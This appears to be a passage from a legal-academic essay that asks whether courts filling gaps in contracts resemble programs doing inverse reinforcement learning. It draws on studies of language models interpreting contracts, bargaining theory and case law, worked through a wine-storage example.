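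### Would the same model give the same answer tomorrow?

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) criticised an earlier paper by Arbel and Hoffman that used language models to interpret words a contract does contain. They argued that the method must give stable answers when it is repeated with small, irrelevant changes, and that those answers must measure what they are supposed to measure.

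Grimmelman and colleagues take their main example from a Florida divorce. The couple's prenuptial agreement counted the years of marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. When Grimmelman and colleagues put the same question to a later version, it favoured the first by more than 2 to 1.

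The wording of the prompt also affected the predictions. The later model gave "first" twice the probability of "second" in "the ___ filing", but gave "second" five times the probability of "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When Grimmelman and colleagues made the question multiple choice, several models mostly picked option A, regardless of its content. Two newer models were less sensitive to the order of the options, but their confidence nearly doubled when the wife was called Jennie and the husband Mark.

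The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested the same weakness on a larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He reworded each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that the models' judgments depended heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model and how he extracted the answer. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) also found unstable answers, and only a weak to moderate correlation between the models' judgments and people's.

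The hidden-term experiments address some of this. Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the options in the main experiment and balanced the position of the correct answer across the 119 contracts, so a bias toward option A could not have produced the high scores. They also used six models, whose answers mostly agreed.

They reply to Choi with their own calculations from his data. By their count, one model, GPT-4.1, changed its verdict in at most 3% of the rewordings for two of his questions and in 2% to 9% for a third. For the other two, it did so in 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%. All five questions came from hotly contested appeals. The reply therefore supports using a model on easier questions, but rewording often changed the verdict on two of Choi's five, and a court is most likely to want help with questions like those.

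Arbel and Hoffman add that people disagree with each other even more than the models do, but their own figures don't really support this as an answer to Choi. On a set of questions about the ordinary meaning of words, the models' answers were about 20 to 24 percentage points away from the average human answer, about the same as a typical person's, which were 21 to 23 points away. These figures also measure distance from the average human answer, whereas Choi's complaint was that a model may contradict itself when someone rephrases the question.

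Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the test on 119 contracts, all six models got the same five hidden terms wrong. Each of these terms reversed a convention. One, for example, allowed a licensee to sublicense to anyone without asking. On two of the five terms, the models gave the same wrong answer.

Grimmelman and colleagues' other test concerns what the answers measure. They argue that no experiment could show whether a model had interpreted a contract correctly, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The hidden terms are a good reply, because they provide a correct answer that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion or the model's output. But Grimmelman and colleagues also insist that each way of questioning a model be validated separately. The models got their high scores by choosing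 among four prepared answers, which a judge doesn't have. When Arbel and Hoffman asked models to write the missing clause themselves, accuracy was 61%, as graded by another language model. It was already 53% when the models had seen only a description of the dispute.

### Torn-out pages

A more basic difference is that the parties to Arbel and Hoffman's contracts had agreed on the hidden terms, whereas the parties to a contract with a gap may never have agreed on anything about the event it leaves out.

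The rest of a contract can reveal a term the parties agreed on. In the concert contract, the researchers hid the clause that preserved the agency's commission if the show did not take place. But the readers could see another section, which said that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". That sentence nearly revealed the hidden clause, though it gave neither the amount nor the exception for gross negligence. The parties would not have written it if they had never thought about cancellations.

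Price can also be a trace of a removed term. Suppose the collector and the warehouse had agreed on a backup generator, and somebody later tore that page out of the contract. The storage fee would probably be higher than in a contract without a generator, and a careful reader could notice this. In the actual wine case, the contract never had such a page, so the fee doesn't include payment for the term the collector wants the court to add.

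Arbel and Hoffman recognise the problem and think the bias could run in either direction. Parties tend to write down what isn't obvious, so the terms they leave out may be easier to predict than the terms they include. But the usual written terms appear many times in a model's training data, and the gaps that reach a court may concern events nobody foresaw. Cases with a predictable answer also tend to settle, which leaves judges with the harder ones. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the 88% can't be used to estimate how often a model would find the right term for a real gap.

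The researchers also say that their results reveal little about openly normative questions or about gaps where the parties disagreed, would have disagreed, or did not want a court to supply the term. They warn that a model may miss the context and get the term wrong in agreements between people outside the commercial mainstream, such as a contractor new to a trade or a religious community with its own customs.

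### Asking the public and watching prices

Surveys are an older way to quantify what a contract means. *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that courts settle disputes over contract language by asking a large, representative group of people what it means and adopting the majority's answer. The paper is about the meaning of words in the contract, but one could ask the same kind of group about a missing term.

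Arbel and Hoffman's lay readers provide a rough test of that idea. A majority of them chose the correct answer about the lawyers' fee and about the bottles, but fewer than a third did about the concert, so a majority vote would have recovered two of the three hidden terms. Three contracts are too few to estimate how reliable the method is, but the lay readers outperformed the lawyers on the bottles, which shows that ordinary readers can sometimes do better than experts who know the industry's habits.

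Whether a court should survey the public depends on what it wants to know. Grimmelmann and colleagues note that American courts readily accept surveys in trademark cases, where a central question is how consumers understand a name. Even in those cases, judges treat a survey as one piece of evidence among several. A contract dispute usually concerns what two particular parties meant, and strangers answering years later cannot report that. Surveys are better suited to the English test for implied terms, which is based on reasonable people in the parties' position, provided that the respondents know something about that position. In the wine case, a court would want to hear from collectors and warehouse managers.

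Arbel and Hoffman point out that consumers form their expectations from the contracts firms have already given them. Someone who has only seen one-sided terms may expect another one, so filling the gap with the term that surveyed consumers expect could give them one they dislike.

Researchers can also observe what people pay, as Listokin did in a field experiment, *The Meaning of Contractual Silence* (2010). According to Arbel and Hoffman's short account, he estimated that buyers priced a contract that was silent about warranties much as if it included the default warranties in the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States. Because these choices involve real money, they are closer than survey answers to the data that IRL uses.

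The prices suggest that buyers did not assume that a silent contract left them unprotected. Some may have known the law, and others may have assumed that any seller would replace a faulty product, but we can't tell which from the prices. A program that inferred a reward function from these prices would need information about what buyers believed silence meant before it could estimate how much they valued a warranty.

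Lawyers' beliefs about the default rule can also explain why a contract omits a term. In *The Sound of Silence*, Choi, Gulati and Ball (2026) studied "sandbagging", in which a buyer completes a purchase despite knowing that one of the seller's statements is false, then claims compensation for it. They examined 3,642 public agreements from 2010 to 2025 and interviewed practitioners. A Delaware decision had created doubt about whether the law allowed sandbagging, but judges informally reassured leading lawyers at conferences and committee meetings. Drafters became confident enough in the default to leave sandbagging out of their contracts. Negotiating an express term would have cost money and caused friction with clients.

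In such a case, predicting the usual default would give the right answer, but largely because the drafters had relied on what courts would do. Their silence is evidence that both sides found the default acceptable, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same rule if the default had been different.

### Predicting a term without inferring an aim

Version (b) of the identity claim, the shared inference step, requires the rest of a contract to carry information about a missing term, and the hidden-term experiments support this. Without such information, a court could not infer the parties' aims from the document. Readers of all kinds predicted the hidden terms better than chance, and rewriting the text shifted the models' predictions, much as new evidence about the collector should shift the judge's view about the generator.

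But a model can predict a missing term without inferring the parties' aims. A model trained on thousands of loan agreements may restore a missing clause because it usually appears alongside the clauses that remain. Similarly, a program can copy an expert's actions without estimating a reward function. On a typical contract, inferring the parties' aims and matching common patterns give the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which one the model did.

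The unusual terms are better evidence, because to predict them a reader has to notice that these parties wanted something different. The models' 59.8% on such terms is far above chance, and a defender of version (b) can reasonably cite it. The bottle clause gives that defender less support. A reader thinking about what CKS stood to lose from months of storage might have expected the clause to mention storage costs, but the models chose the price printed at the front of the contract. This suggests they were matching patterns in the document, at least on that question. But it is only one clause, and a person who understood CKS's aims perfectly could also have guessed the wrong price.

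Because typical deals were so important to the models' predictions, much of the inference was about the aims of parties to this type of contract in general, with some adjustment for the particular text. That fits Shavell's model, which has a population of types, better than it fits the idea of discovering what these two parties privately wanted. Version (b) is compatible with this if its defenders accept that the prior often influences the inference more than the evidence does.

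Version (a) needs much more, because it claims that the program's answer would be the term the court ought to supply. Arbel and Hoffman marked an answer correct if it matched what the parties had written, but courts use a different standard. For example, the bottle contract would still work without the inventory clause, since Milo's could keep ordering and paying for bottles. An English judge might well refuse to imply the clause, even though a reader who predicted it would be marked correct.

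Arbel and Hoffman would let each side submit a model's prediction as evidence, with the prompt and settings disclosed, and would let parties name a model in the contract in advance. The judge would still have to decide whether to enforce what the parties would have said, even if a model recovered every hidden term.

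## What if the parties had no shared preference on the point?

The parties had agreed on the terms that Arbel and Hoffman hid. But some gaps exist because the parties knew they disagreed, and in those cases there was never a shared preference for a court to find.

IRL has a milder version of this problem. When several reward functions fit the same behaviour, one of them may still be the person's own, even if we can't tell which from the record. When the parties to a contract disagreed, better evidence would only make it clearer that they wanted different things.

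### Three kinds of silence

The wine contract has no term on power cuts, and at least three different histories could explain this.

In the first case, the collector and the manager both assumed that staff would restart the cooling when the power came back, though neither wrote it down. They had agreed on this, so a judge who reads that duty into the contract is stating a fact about them.

In the second case, neither party thought about power cuts. They had no view on generators, but their aims and costs may suggest an answer, just as the order for an oak floor suggested maple in Shavell's example.

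In the third case, the collector asked for a generator, which would have cost the warehouse 60 and was worth 100 to the collector. The collector offered to pay 70 extra, the manager held out for 90, and they signed the storage contract with a note to settle the matter later. Both would have gained from a generator at any price between 60 and 100, but they never shared a preference about which price.

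A judge can estimate a shared preference only in the first two histories, and in the second, where the parties overlooked the point, only by assuming that their aims would have led them to a single term. If they had thought about power cuts, they might have haggled and failed to agree.

Vague wording can also be deliberate. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) defends vague terms as a way to spend less on drafting and more on litigation if a dispute arises. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis) considers whether companies should follow the common advice to write more precise acquisition agreements. Parties who choose a standard such as "commercially reasonable efforts" have agreed on something, because they expect a court to apply it, whereas parties who write "to be agreed" have kept the decision for themselves.

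Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, explains why people sign contracts with such gaps. Negotiators often settle the easy points first, because an early dispute over a hard one could end the negotiation. They may expect the hard point to become easier later, or hope that it never matters. He contrasts leaving a term open with appointing an arbitrator, which suits people who would accept a compromise but disagree about what is fair. People who leave a term open want to be able to veto a compromise they dislike.

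Some of these disagreements might still have ended in a shared answer. Ben-Shahar draws on a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Roughly, two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing, because each will treat the other's opinion as evidence. For example, if a firm's owner insists on a high price, a buyer may infer that the firm is worth more than she thought. Further talks can therefore resolve disagreements that come from private information, but those that come from different tastes or prejudices may last forever.

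The collector and the manager disagreed about how to divide a gain of 40, and no fact about the grid would settle that. If they had disagreed only about how often the grid fails, a judge could reasonably try to work out where further talks would have led.

### A price left open

American courts traditionally refused to enforce a deal that lacked a price. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), New York's highest court held that an employer's promise to give an employee "a fair share" of the profits was too indefinite to enforce.

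Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, illustrates the older rule with a person, A, who agrees to perform a service for B at a price "to be agreed upon in the future". A starts work and B backs out. Samuel Williston, the leading American writer on contracts in the early twentieth century, thought B owed nothing under the contract because either side could refuse to agree on a price, so there was no promise for the law to enforce. A would lose even with good evidence of the market price.

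The economists' version of the hypothetical bargain doesn't determine a price either. A higher price takes from one party exactly what it gives the other, so every price at which both still gain produces the same joint surplus. A program that maximised joint surplus would choose for the warehouse to have a generator, but it would score a fee of 70 and a fee of 90 equally.

Later American law is more willing to fill the gap. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the court first asks whether the parties meant to be bound before they had settled the price. If they did, and they never settle it, the court sets a reasonable price as of the time for delivery. If they meant to be bound only once they had agreed on a price, there is no contract. A program that infers aims from evidence could try to work out whether the parties meant to be bound, since that depends on their intentions, but the court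 usually takes the reasonable price from the market.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* moves further from the hypothetical bargain. On Speidel's reading of its official comments, a court that finds no agreement on an essential term should supply one that "comports with community standards of fairness and policy", rather than the one the parties would probably have chosen. Speidel complains that the *Restatement* hardly explains how a court should find those standards, or who has to prove them.

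Sometimes the parties believe they have agreed when they haven't. In another of Speidel's examples, a contract sets a base price "subject to escalation". The supplier thinks this refers to an index of wholesale prices, and the buyer thinks it refers to consumer prices. Under the *Restatement*, if only one party had reason to know of the misunderstanding, the other party's meaning applies. If the parties were equally at fault, and the difference is important enough, there is no contract. A program could discover that the parties had different indexes in mind, but it would find no shared preference, whereas the legal rule uses fault to choose between the two meanings.

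Many American courts now take a middle course with agreements to agree, requiring both sides to make an honest effort to reach agreement. A party who walks away without making that effort may have to compensate the other for some of what it spent in reliance on the deal, but the court doesn't write the missing term.

### Only one solution

English courts have a similar difficulty when the contract is plainly binding but one party wants to add a term. The main authority is the Court of Appeal's 1994 decision in *Philips Electronique v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd*. Sir Thomas Bingham said that when a long and carefully drafted contract doesn't cover some event, a judge often can't tell whether the parties overlooked it or left it out on purpose. They may have suspected they would never agree on it and said nothing "in the hope that the eventuality will not occur".

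He also warned that judges consider a missing term with hindsight, after something has gone wrong, and may be tempted to write one that suits what happened. A court can therefore imply a term only if the parties would have wanted to provide for the event had they foreseen it, and there was either "only one contractual solution" or one among several that "would without doubt have been preferred".

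Bingham had applied similar reasoning in a 1987 shipping case. The contract was for the hire of a ship for a voyage, and it contained no promise that the port would be safe. He refused to imply one, partly because the parties might have left it out deliberately. In a later dispute over a man's right to stay on as a company director, the trial judge implied a term, but the Court of Appeal rejected it. According to Macfarlanes' *Contractual interpretation*, a note by a London law firm, the appeal judges thought the term would rewrite the contract to provide just one idea of a sensible solution.

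The collector would find it hard to meet Bingham's standard even if nobody had discussed power cuts. The parties could have dealt with the risk through a generator, a warning, an insurance policy or a lower fee. To succeed, the collector would have to show that both sides would undoubtedly have chosen the generator, not just that they would have wanted to do something about power cuts.

### Enforcing the other side's terms

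Ben-Shahar thinks courts have limited themselves too sharply to either supplying a reasonable price or refusing to enforce the contract. Supplying a price imposes a compromise that each side had kept the right to reject, while refusing enforcement discards everything the parties did agree on. He proposes letting a party enforce a deliberately incomplete contract, but only with the missing term set in the other side's favour, within reason.

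In Ben-Shahar's main example, a landlord and a tenant agree on everything except the rent, and reasonable rents for such a property run from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A court that tried to imitate the parties' will might choose $4,000. Under his rule, a tenant who sues to enforce the lease must pay $5,000, while a landlord who sues can collect only $3,000. Either party can choose not to sue if it doesn't want the lease on those terms.

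Some courts have done something like this. In a 1961 California case, a buyer agreed to pay $50,000 for 16 of the seller's 450 acres, with the exact location to be settled later. The seller then backed out. The court let the buyer enforce the sale for whichever 16 acres the seller picked, rather than throwing out the contract or choosing a reasonable plot itself. Other courts have let buyers enforce contracts that left the credit terms open, provided the buyers paid the whole price in cash.

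The proposal rests on a different idea from the hypothetical bargain. Ben-Shahar argues that a landlord who demanded $5,000 has no good reason to reject a lease at that rent. He doesn't suggest that the landlord and the tenant would both have agreed to it. He also argues that partial commitments of this kind encourage people to invest in a deal before they have finished negotiating it.

Robert Scott, another contracts scholar, thinks courts should leave many indefinite agreements alone, because the parties chose to rely on trust and reciprocity instead of the law. Ben-Shahar replies that people who wanted no legal commitment are unlikely to have put the agreed parts into formal legal language, and that his rule is for cases where informal talks have failed. A harder question is how a court would find the defendant's favourite term when neither side ever made an offer. The court would have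 to decide what "within reason" means, which requires evidence about what people in such a position typically demand.

The wine dispute shows the rule's appeal and one of its limits. Before any power cut, the collector could insist on a generator at the manager's price of 90, or the manager could install one and charge the collector's price of 70. The court would never have to choose 80, which neither had accepted. But suppose the collector waits until the wine has spoiled, then offers the 90 and claims the value of the wine. The manager wanted 90 whether or not the power failed, so to respect those terms the court would have to make the collector commit before knowing which would happen.

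IRL could help a court apply Ben-Shahar's rule by estimating what each side wanted. On the same evidence, the court would then set the fee at 90 if the collector sued and at 70 if the warehouse sued. But a program that estimated one shared reward function from that evidence would give the same answer whichever side sued.

### Could a cautious program refuse as well?

In the earlier version of the wine case, where nobody had discussed power cuts, a clause about temperature logs raised the probability p that the collector was cautious to 73%. The generator adds 40p − 30(1 − p) to the joint surplus on average, which is positive whenever p is above 43%, so an agent that maximises expected value would include it. But a term with a 73% chance of suiting the parties doesn't go without saying, and it falls short of "without doubt".

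Someone who thinks gap-filling is preference learning can reply that a program need not act on its best guess. Its designer could have it add a term only if the probability that the term is the best one is at least 95%. Suppose the contract contained several independent clues, each as strong as the logging clause. One clue gives a probability of 73% that the generator term is best, two give 91% and three give 98%. The program would then add the generator term only after the third clue, much as Bingham's rule seems to require.

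The reply is good but incomplete, because the 95% threshold needs a justification. It makes sense only if wrongly adding the generator is 19 times as bad as wrongly leaving it out. Leaving it out when the collector is cautious makes the parties 40 worse off, so adding it when the collector is thrifty would have to make them 760 worse off, but the actual figure is 30. Nearly all the caution therefore comes from the designer, not from anything the program has learned about the collector or the warehouse. People who sign contracts may generally prefer courts to be this careful, but that would need separate evidence.

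A program that abstains because it is unsure can often ask its user or wait for more data, but a judge has to decide the case, and asking the parties is not much use once they are fighting over spoiled wine. If the judge refuses to add the term, the warehouse wins. If the judge finds the whole agreement too indefinite, as in *Varney*, even the parts that both sides accepted become unenforceable. A robot that stops in front of unfamiliar ground has also chosen an outcome, but it can usually hand the problem to somebody else.

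The confidence threshold fails altogether in the version where the parties haggled. If their letters prove what the generator was worth to each side, the program can calculate with certainty that including it would create a surplus, and will add it however high the threshold is set. A court that respected the parties' decision to leave the matter open would still refuse to add the generator.

A better repair is to let the program consider the possibility that the parties had no shared preference. Bayesian inference only divides probability among the hypotheses it starts with, so if they all include a shared preference, the program will always infer one. If its designer adds the hypothesis that the parties disagreed and wanted to keep the decision for themselves, the letters and the note about settling the matter later will make that hypothesis very probable. The program could then leave the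 gap unfilled because the parties didn't want anyone else to fill it.

The law on payment terms fits this account quite well. If a contract for goods doesn't say when the buyer must pay, the Commercial Code makes the full price due when the buyer receives the goods. If the parties write that they will agree on the payment terms later, a court may refuse to enforce the contract, as a New York court did in 1927, decades before the Code. Ben-Shahar infers that courts refuse because the parties chose to reserve the term, not because the term is important, since courts readily supply equally important terms elsewhere. A program that had learned to recognise that choice would also treat the two contracts differently.

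### Doubt about a fact, or a limit on power?

If courts set a threshold for filling gaps because they are unsure what the parties wanted, enough evidence should always satisfy it. But if the threshold limits the courts' power to make contracts for people, a judge who knew everything about the parties' wishes could still have to refuse to fill the gap.

Bingham's reasoning in *Philips* supports both readings. He said it is hard to infer the parties' intentions with confidence when they have left something out of a detailed contract, which is a point about evidence. His test of a single solution is also at least partly about evidence, because it depends on how sure a judge can be that the parties would have chosen one term over the others. But he also called the implication of terms an "extraordinary power" that the law restricts because it is so intrusive, and intrusiveness would be a reason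 for restraint even if judges never guessed wrong.

Lord Neuberger's restatement of the law in *Marks and Spencer* is harder to explain as a response to doubt about the parties' wishes. He endorsed Bingham's approach, but the UK Supreme Court also requires more than a belief that the parties would have agreed to the term. This rule has no exception for overwhelming evidence that they would have agreed, so it seems to do more than guard against judges who overestimate how well they know the parties' wishes. The Delaware Supreme Court similarly refused the sellers' term in the *Johnson & Johnson* case without deciding whether the parties would have agreed to it.

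The older American rule on open prices is also mainly about power. The first *Restatement*, which Williston helped to write, explained that contract law "deals only with duties defined by the expressions of the parties". Proof of a market price could not help A, because a market price could not replace the parties' missing agreement.

That limit is not inherent in the idea of a contract, however. Under the Commercial Code, courts set a price when the parties meant to be bound but did not settle one. Legislators gave judges a power that Williston thought they could not have, without relying on any new way to find out what buyers and sellers want.

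Speidel connects the two readings. He worries that courts lack a clear method for supplying terms, which makes their power hard to justify in a field where liability is supposed to rest on consent. If so, a more reliable way of inferring what parties wanted would make judges' intervention more legitimate. This is plausible for gaps left by oversight, where better evidence might reveal a term that both sides would have accepted. But it would not help in the version of the generator case where the parties haggled, because the judge already knows what each side wanted and they never consented to a price.

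## Whose preferences enter the bargain, and how do two sets become one term?

In the version of the wine case where the parties haggled, the judge knew what a generator was worth to each side but still could not say what the collector should pay for it. This problem does not arise in standard IRL, which infers one reward function from one agent's behavior. A contract has two parties, and on some points a gain for one is a loss for the other. Shavell's model of the court starts from a single joint payoff, so someone must already have combined the two parties' preferences. Contract scholars have suggested adding up the two sides' gains, dividing the gains by a formula from bargaining theory, or copying the division that the parties' actual bargaining power would have produced.

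### Adding up the gains

The surplus rule includes the generator because its value to the collector, 100, exceeds its cost to the warehouse, 60. To compare those figures, a court needs a common unit, which IRL doesn't supply. Doubling every reward leaves a person's behaviour unchanged, so if a program learns one reward function for the collector and another for the warehouse, their behaviour doesn't determine how many units of the first equal one unit of the second. If the program happened to halve the collector's rewards, the generator would score 50 − 60, or −10, and the rule would exclude it. Economists avoid this by measuring both sides in money, using the amount each would pay or accept. That works well between businesses, though it gives more weight to whoever has more to spend.

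Adding up the parties' gains and losses also ignores who gains and who loses. Craswell (1992), in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*, explains why this matters less in contracts than elsewhere. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. Under the stricter Pareto test, nobody may lose. A rule that lets factories pollute can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test but fail the Pareto test, because the neighbours cannot charge for the smoke. But a warehouse that expects to owe its customers a generator can raise its fee before it signs. If all customers were alike, and all warehouses too, any term that passed the Kaldor-Hicks test would also pass the Pareto test.

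Craswell adds that the hypothetical bargain contributes nothing to this reasoning, because economists first identify the term whose gains exceed its losses and then, as shorthand, call it the term rational parties would have agreed to.

Gerhart and Kostritsky (2015), in *Efficient Contextualism*, keep the surplus rule but drop the assumption that the parties shared an intention on the disputed point. Each side tells the court which facts would make its version of the term the more valuable, and the court weighs the evidence for each set. The collector would have to show that protection from outages was worth more than 60, and the warehouse that it was worth less. The court is still inferring hidden preferences, so version (b) of the identity claim, the shared inference step, can hold without a joint intention. But the method works only for terms that change the size of the surplus.

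### The missing price

If the collector and the warehouse had bargained as equals, they would have added the generator, raised the storage fee by 80 and gained 20 each. A court that fills the gap after the wine has spoiled typically adds the duty and leaves the fee alone. The warehouse then bears a cost of 60 to give the collector something worth 100, and gets nothing in return. The joint surplus is still 40, so the result satisfies the surplus rule. But the warehouse would never have agreed to provide a generator at the old fee, so the court has enforced the duty from the hypothetical bargain without the higher fee. Johnson & Johnson made this kind of objection about the price of the harder regulatory route.

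A court could deduct the missing price from the compensation, but Craswell thinks the adjustment is seldom worth making because most gaps concern unlikely events. If a product carries a 0.1% risk of a $100,000 accident, a seller would charge roughly $100 to take on that risk, so a buyer who suffered the accident would collect $99,900 instead of $100,000. The wine case looks similar if the wine was worth 10,000 and the chance of a ruinous power cut was 1%. Protection was then worth 100, and deducting the missing 80 would leave the collector with 9,920.

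This argument is weaker for common events. If the grid fails in half of all summers and each failure spoils wine worth 200, protection is again worth 100, but deducting 80 would take away 40% of the award. Craswell's more important reply is that parties who know the legal rule when they sign will already have adjusted the fee for it. This reply depends on the parties knowing the rule, so it doesn't help a warehouse that didn't expect the new duty.

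The missing price may also help to explain why judges prefer modest duties, as in *The Moorcock*. When a duty is small, it matters less that nobody paid for it. If the fee stays the same, having to warn customers costs the warehouse 5, while having to buy a generator costs it 60.

The fee is only one of the terms that would have changed. Burton (2016) argues in *Collapsing Illusions* that efficiency often depends on a cluster of related clauses, not a single term. In his example, a seller promises a new sailboat "of the first quality", but the buyer must accept the boat whatever its defects, report any defect within seven days and sue within thirty. She can ask only for repair or replacement. These restrictions leave the promise of quality worth very little. Similarly, a generator would be worth much less than 100 to the collector if another clause already made the warehouse replace spoiled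 bottles. A program that estimated the generator's value without reading the other clauses would get the wrong number.

### Nash's solution

A theory of bargaining is meant to determine the price as well as the duty. *A bargaining theory approach to default provisions and disclosure rules* (Coleman, Heckathorn and Maser, 1991) begins with a contract that covers every contingency, made by rational, fully informed parties. Such a contract would be efficient, meaning that neither party could do better except at the other's expense. But a contract can meet this standard whether it prices a generator at 61 or at 99.

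Jules Coleman went further in his book *Risks and Wrongs*. As Craswell describes the book, Coleman requires rational bargainers to claim every possible gain and to leave nobody worse off than without a deal. He also requires "division rationality", a principle for sharing the gain.

The best-known principle of this kind comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

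$$(u_C-d_C)(u_W-d_W)$$

u_C is the collector's utility from the agreement, d_C is its utility if they fail to agree, and u_W and d_W are the same quantities for the warehouse. Suppose both parties care only about money, and failing to agree means keeping the storage contract without a generator. If the fee rises by f, the product is (100 − f)(f − 60). It equals 300 at a rise of 70, 400 at 80 and 300 at 90. The solution is a rise of 80, which leaves each side 20 better off.

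Nash listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this formula meets them all. The solution must be efficient, and it must treat parties in identical positions identically. The result must not change when options the parties would not have chosen are removed, or when one party's utility is measured on a different scale. This last condition is useful when a program learns reward functions. Halving the collector's rewards halves the product at every fee, so the best fee is still 80, whereas the same change reversed the answer under the surplus rule.

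The shape of the utilities still matters. Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, point out that economists usually assume, for convenience, that each extra unit of money is worth as much to a bargainer as the last, and that any other assumption changes the division. If the collector's satisfaction grows only with the square root of the gain, the fee rises by about 87 instead of 80, because the first few units matter most to the collector, who concedes more to make sure of getting them.

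The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the plain storage contract is worth 50 to the collector and 10 to the warehouse. If the parties would have kept that contract anyway, the fee rises by 80. If they would have walked away from the whole deal, they are dividing a gain of 100, so the fee has to rise by 100 to leave each with 50. The contract they signed does not show which fallback would have applied. Craswell criticises Coleman for not defining the fallback once a bargain involves many buyers and sellers. He also observes that Coleman largely drops division rationality in the book when turning to actual legal problems.

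One defence of Nash's formula is that ordinary haggling can produce the same division. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* describe a model in which two people take turns making offers and lose something with every delay. Each offer gives the other person just enough to make waiting pointless, so the losses from delay alone determine the division. As those losses shrink and the possible number of rounds grows, the division between two equally patient people approaches the Nash solution. If one person is more patient, that person gets more.

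### Following bargaining power

Unequal patience is one source of bargaining power, and Ben-Shahar argues in his 2009 essay that courts should take such power into account. He accepts the surplus rule for terms that change the size of the gain. For terms that only move money from one party to the other, he thinks the parties have no joint will for a court to imitate. He argues that the court should estimate how the two parties would have divided the gain, and favour the stronger one.

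His example of the problem is *Oglebay Norton v. Armco* (1990), in which two large companies had a long-term contract for shipping iron ore. Their price formula stopped working and they could not agree on another. The Ohio courts found that any rate between $5.00 and $7.44 a ton would be reasonable. No rate in that range was more efficient than the rest, and the trial court ordered the two chief executives to meet and mediate future prices.

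Ben-Shahar also describes the market for car parts, where a few manufacturers buy from many suppliers. Their standard contracts often leave open the price of "service parts", the replacements sold to dealers and car owners. When carmakers do set this price, they sometimes take nearly all the profit. Nissan's contract, for example, required suppliers to sell service parts for fifteen years at the price set for parts used in production, which is usually the lowest. If a court filled the gap in another carmaker's contract by splitting the profit equally, the result would therefore be very different from the deal the parties would have signed.

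He concedes that this probably isn't fair, but argues that fairness to the weaker party won't last, because a strong party that expects an equal split will write its own price into the next contract. Both sides then pay for the extra drafting, and the weaker one may also be humiliated by having the term dictated to it.

In the wine case, if the warehouse can capture a share s of the gain, the fee rises by 60 + 40s. Suppose the warehouse owns the only cooled cellar in town and can capture three quarters of the gain.

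| Rule | Rise in fee | Collector's gain | Warehouse's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest joint surplus | Anything from 60 to 100 | 40 down to 0 | 0 up to 40 |
| Nash solution | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Bargaining power | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Duty added at the old fee | 0 | 100 | −60 |

The first three rules all include the generator and differ only about money. But if the court cannot alter the fee, the surplus rule still adds the generator while the other two leave it out, because no warehouse would accept a loss of 60, whatever its bargaining power.

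Courts already assess bargaining power when someone claims to have signed under duress, and Ben-Shahar thinks a rough estimate is often good enough. But in duress cases the weaker party has an incentive to prove its weakness. Under Ben-Shahar's rule the stronger party would have to prove its strength, which might attract an antitrust investigation or lose the sympathy of a jury. The gap itself can also be misleading, because a strong party may have kept quiet about a point it knew the other side would resist, or used its leverage on the terms it did write down. A court therefore has to estimate how much power the party had left to bargain for the missing term.

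### What a fee can reveal

Could a program learn both the preferences and the power from deals that other people have made? Suppose it finds a warehouse that did agree to provide a generator and raised its fee by 80. If the generator cost the warehouse c and was worth v to its customer, then

$$80 = c + s(v-c)$$

This is one equation with three unknowns. A cost of 60, a value of 100 and a warehouse's share of one half satisfy it. So do a cost of 70, a value of 110 and a share of one quarter. Even if we know from the warehouse's accounts that the cost was 60, the customer may have valued the generator at 100 and bargained for an equal split of the gain, or valued it at 140 and bargained the warehouse down to a quarter.

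The difference matters when circumstances change. If fuel becomes expensive and a generator costs 105, the customer should still have one if they value it at 110, but not if they value it at 100. We can't tell from the fee of 80 which answer is right. The slippery grid raised the same problem, but here a second hidden quantity, bargaining power, adds to the ambiguity.

Chiappori and colleagues worked out what an observer can learn in principle from how two people divide a sum of money. Their observer has more information than most judges. In the basic case, the observer knows the size of the sum and what each person would receive without a deal, and sees how the division changes as these vary, but does not know either person's utilities. Even so, if nothing restricts the two people's utilities and fallbacks, every efficient way of dividing the money fits Nash's solution for some combination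 of utilities and fallbacks, so no pattern of efficient divisions could show that people do not bargain as Nash proposed.

The theory becomes testable if the value of having no deal does not depend on the size of the sum and if, for each person, something affects that person's position but not the other's. To recover the utilities themselves, the observer must also either know one person's utilities in advance or have, for each person, something that changes the value of walking away but not the value of a deal. This might be the rent at a rival cellar for the collector, and a waiting list for the cooled room for the warehouse.

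Economists can learn preferences from bargains this way, and they have reason to do so when they have data on many similar negotiations, but a court usually has only one contract. The court also doesn't know the size of the sum, which in the wine case is the difference between the generator's value and its cost, two of the numbers the court is trying to find.

### Programs that observe several agents

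Someone who thinks gap-filling is preference learning can reply that IRL is no longer limited to one agent. Multi-agent IRL infers a reward function for each of several agents whose actions affect one another. Inverse game theory does the same for the players of a game. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes a typical version in which each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. The program searches for weights that would make the observed actions an equilibrium, which usually means that no player could do better by changing only their own action.

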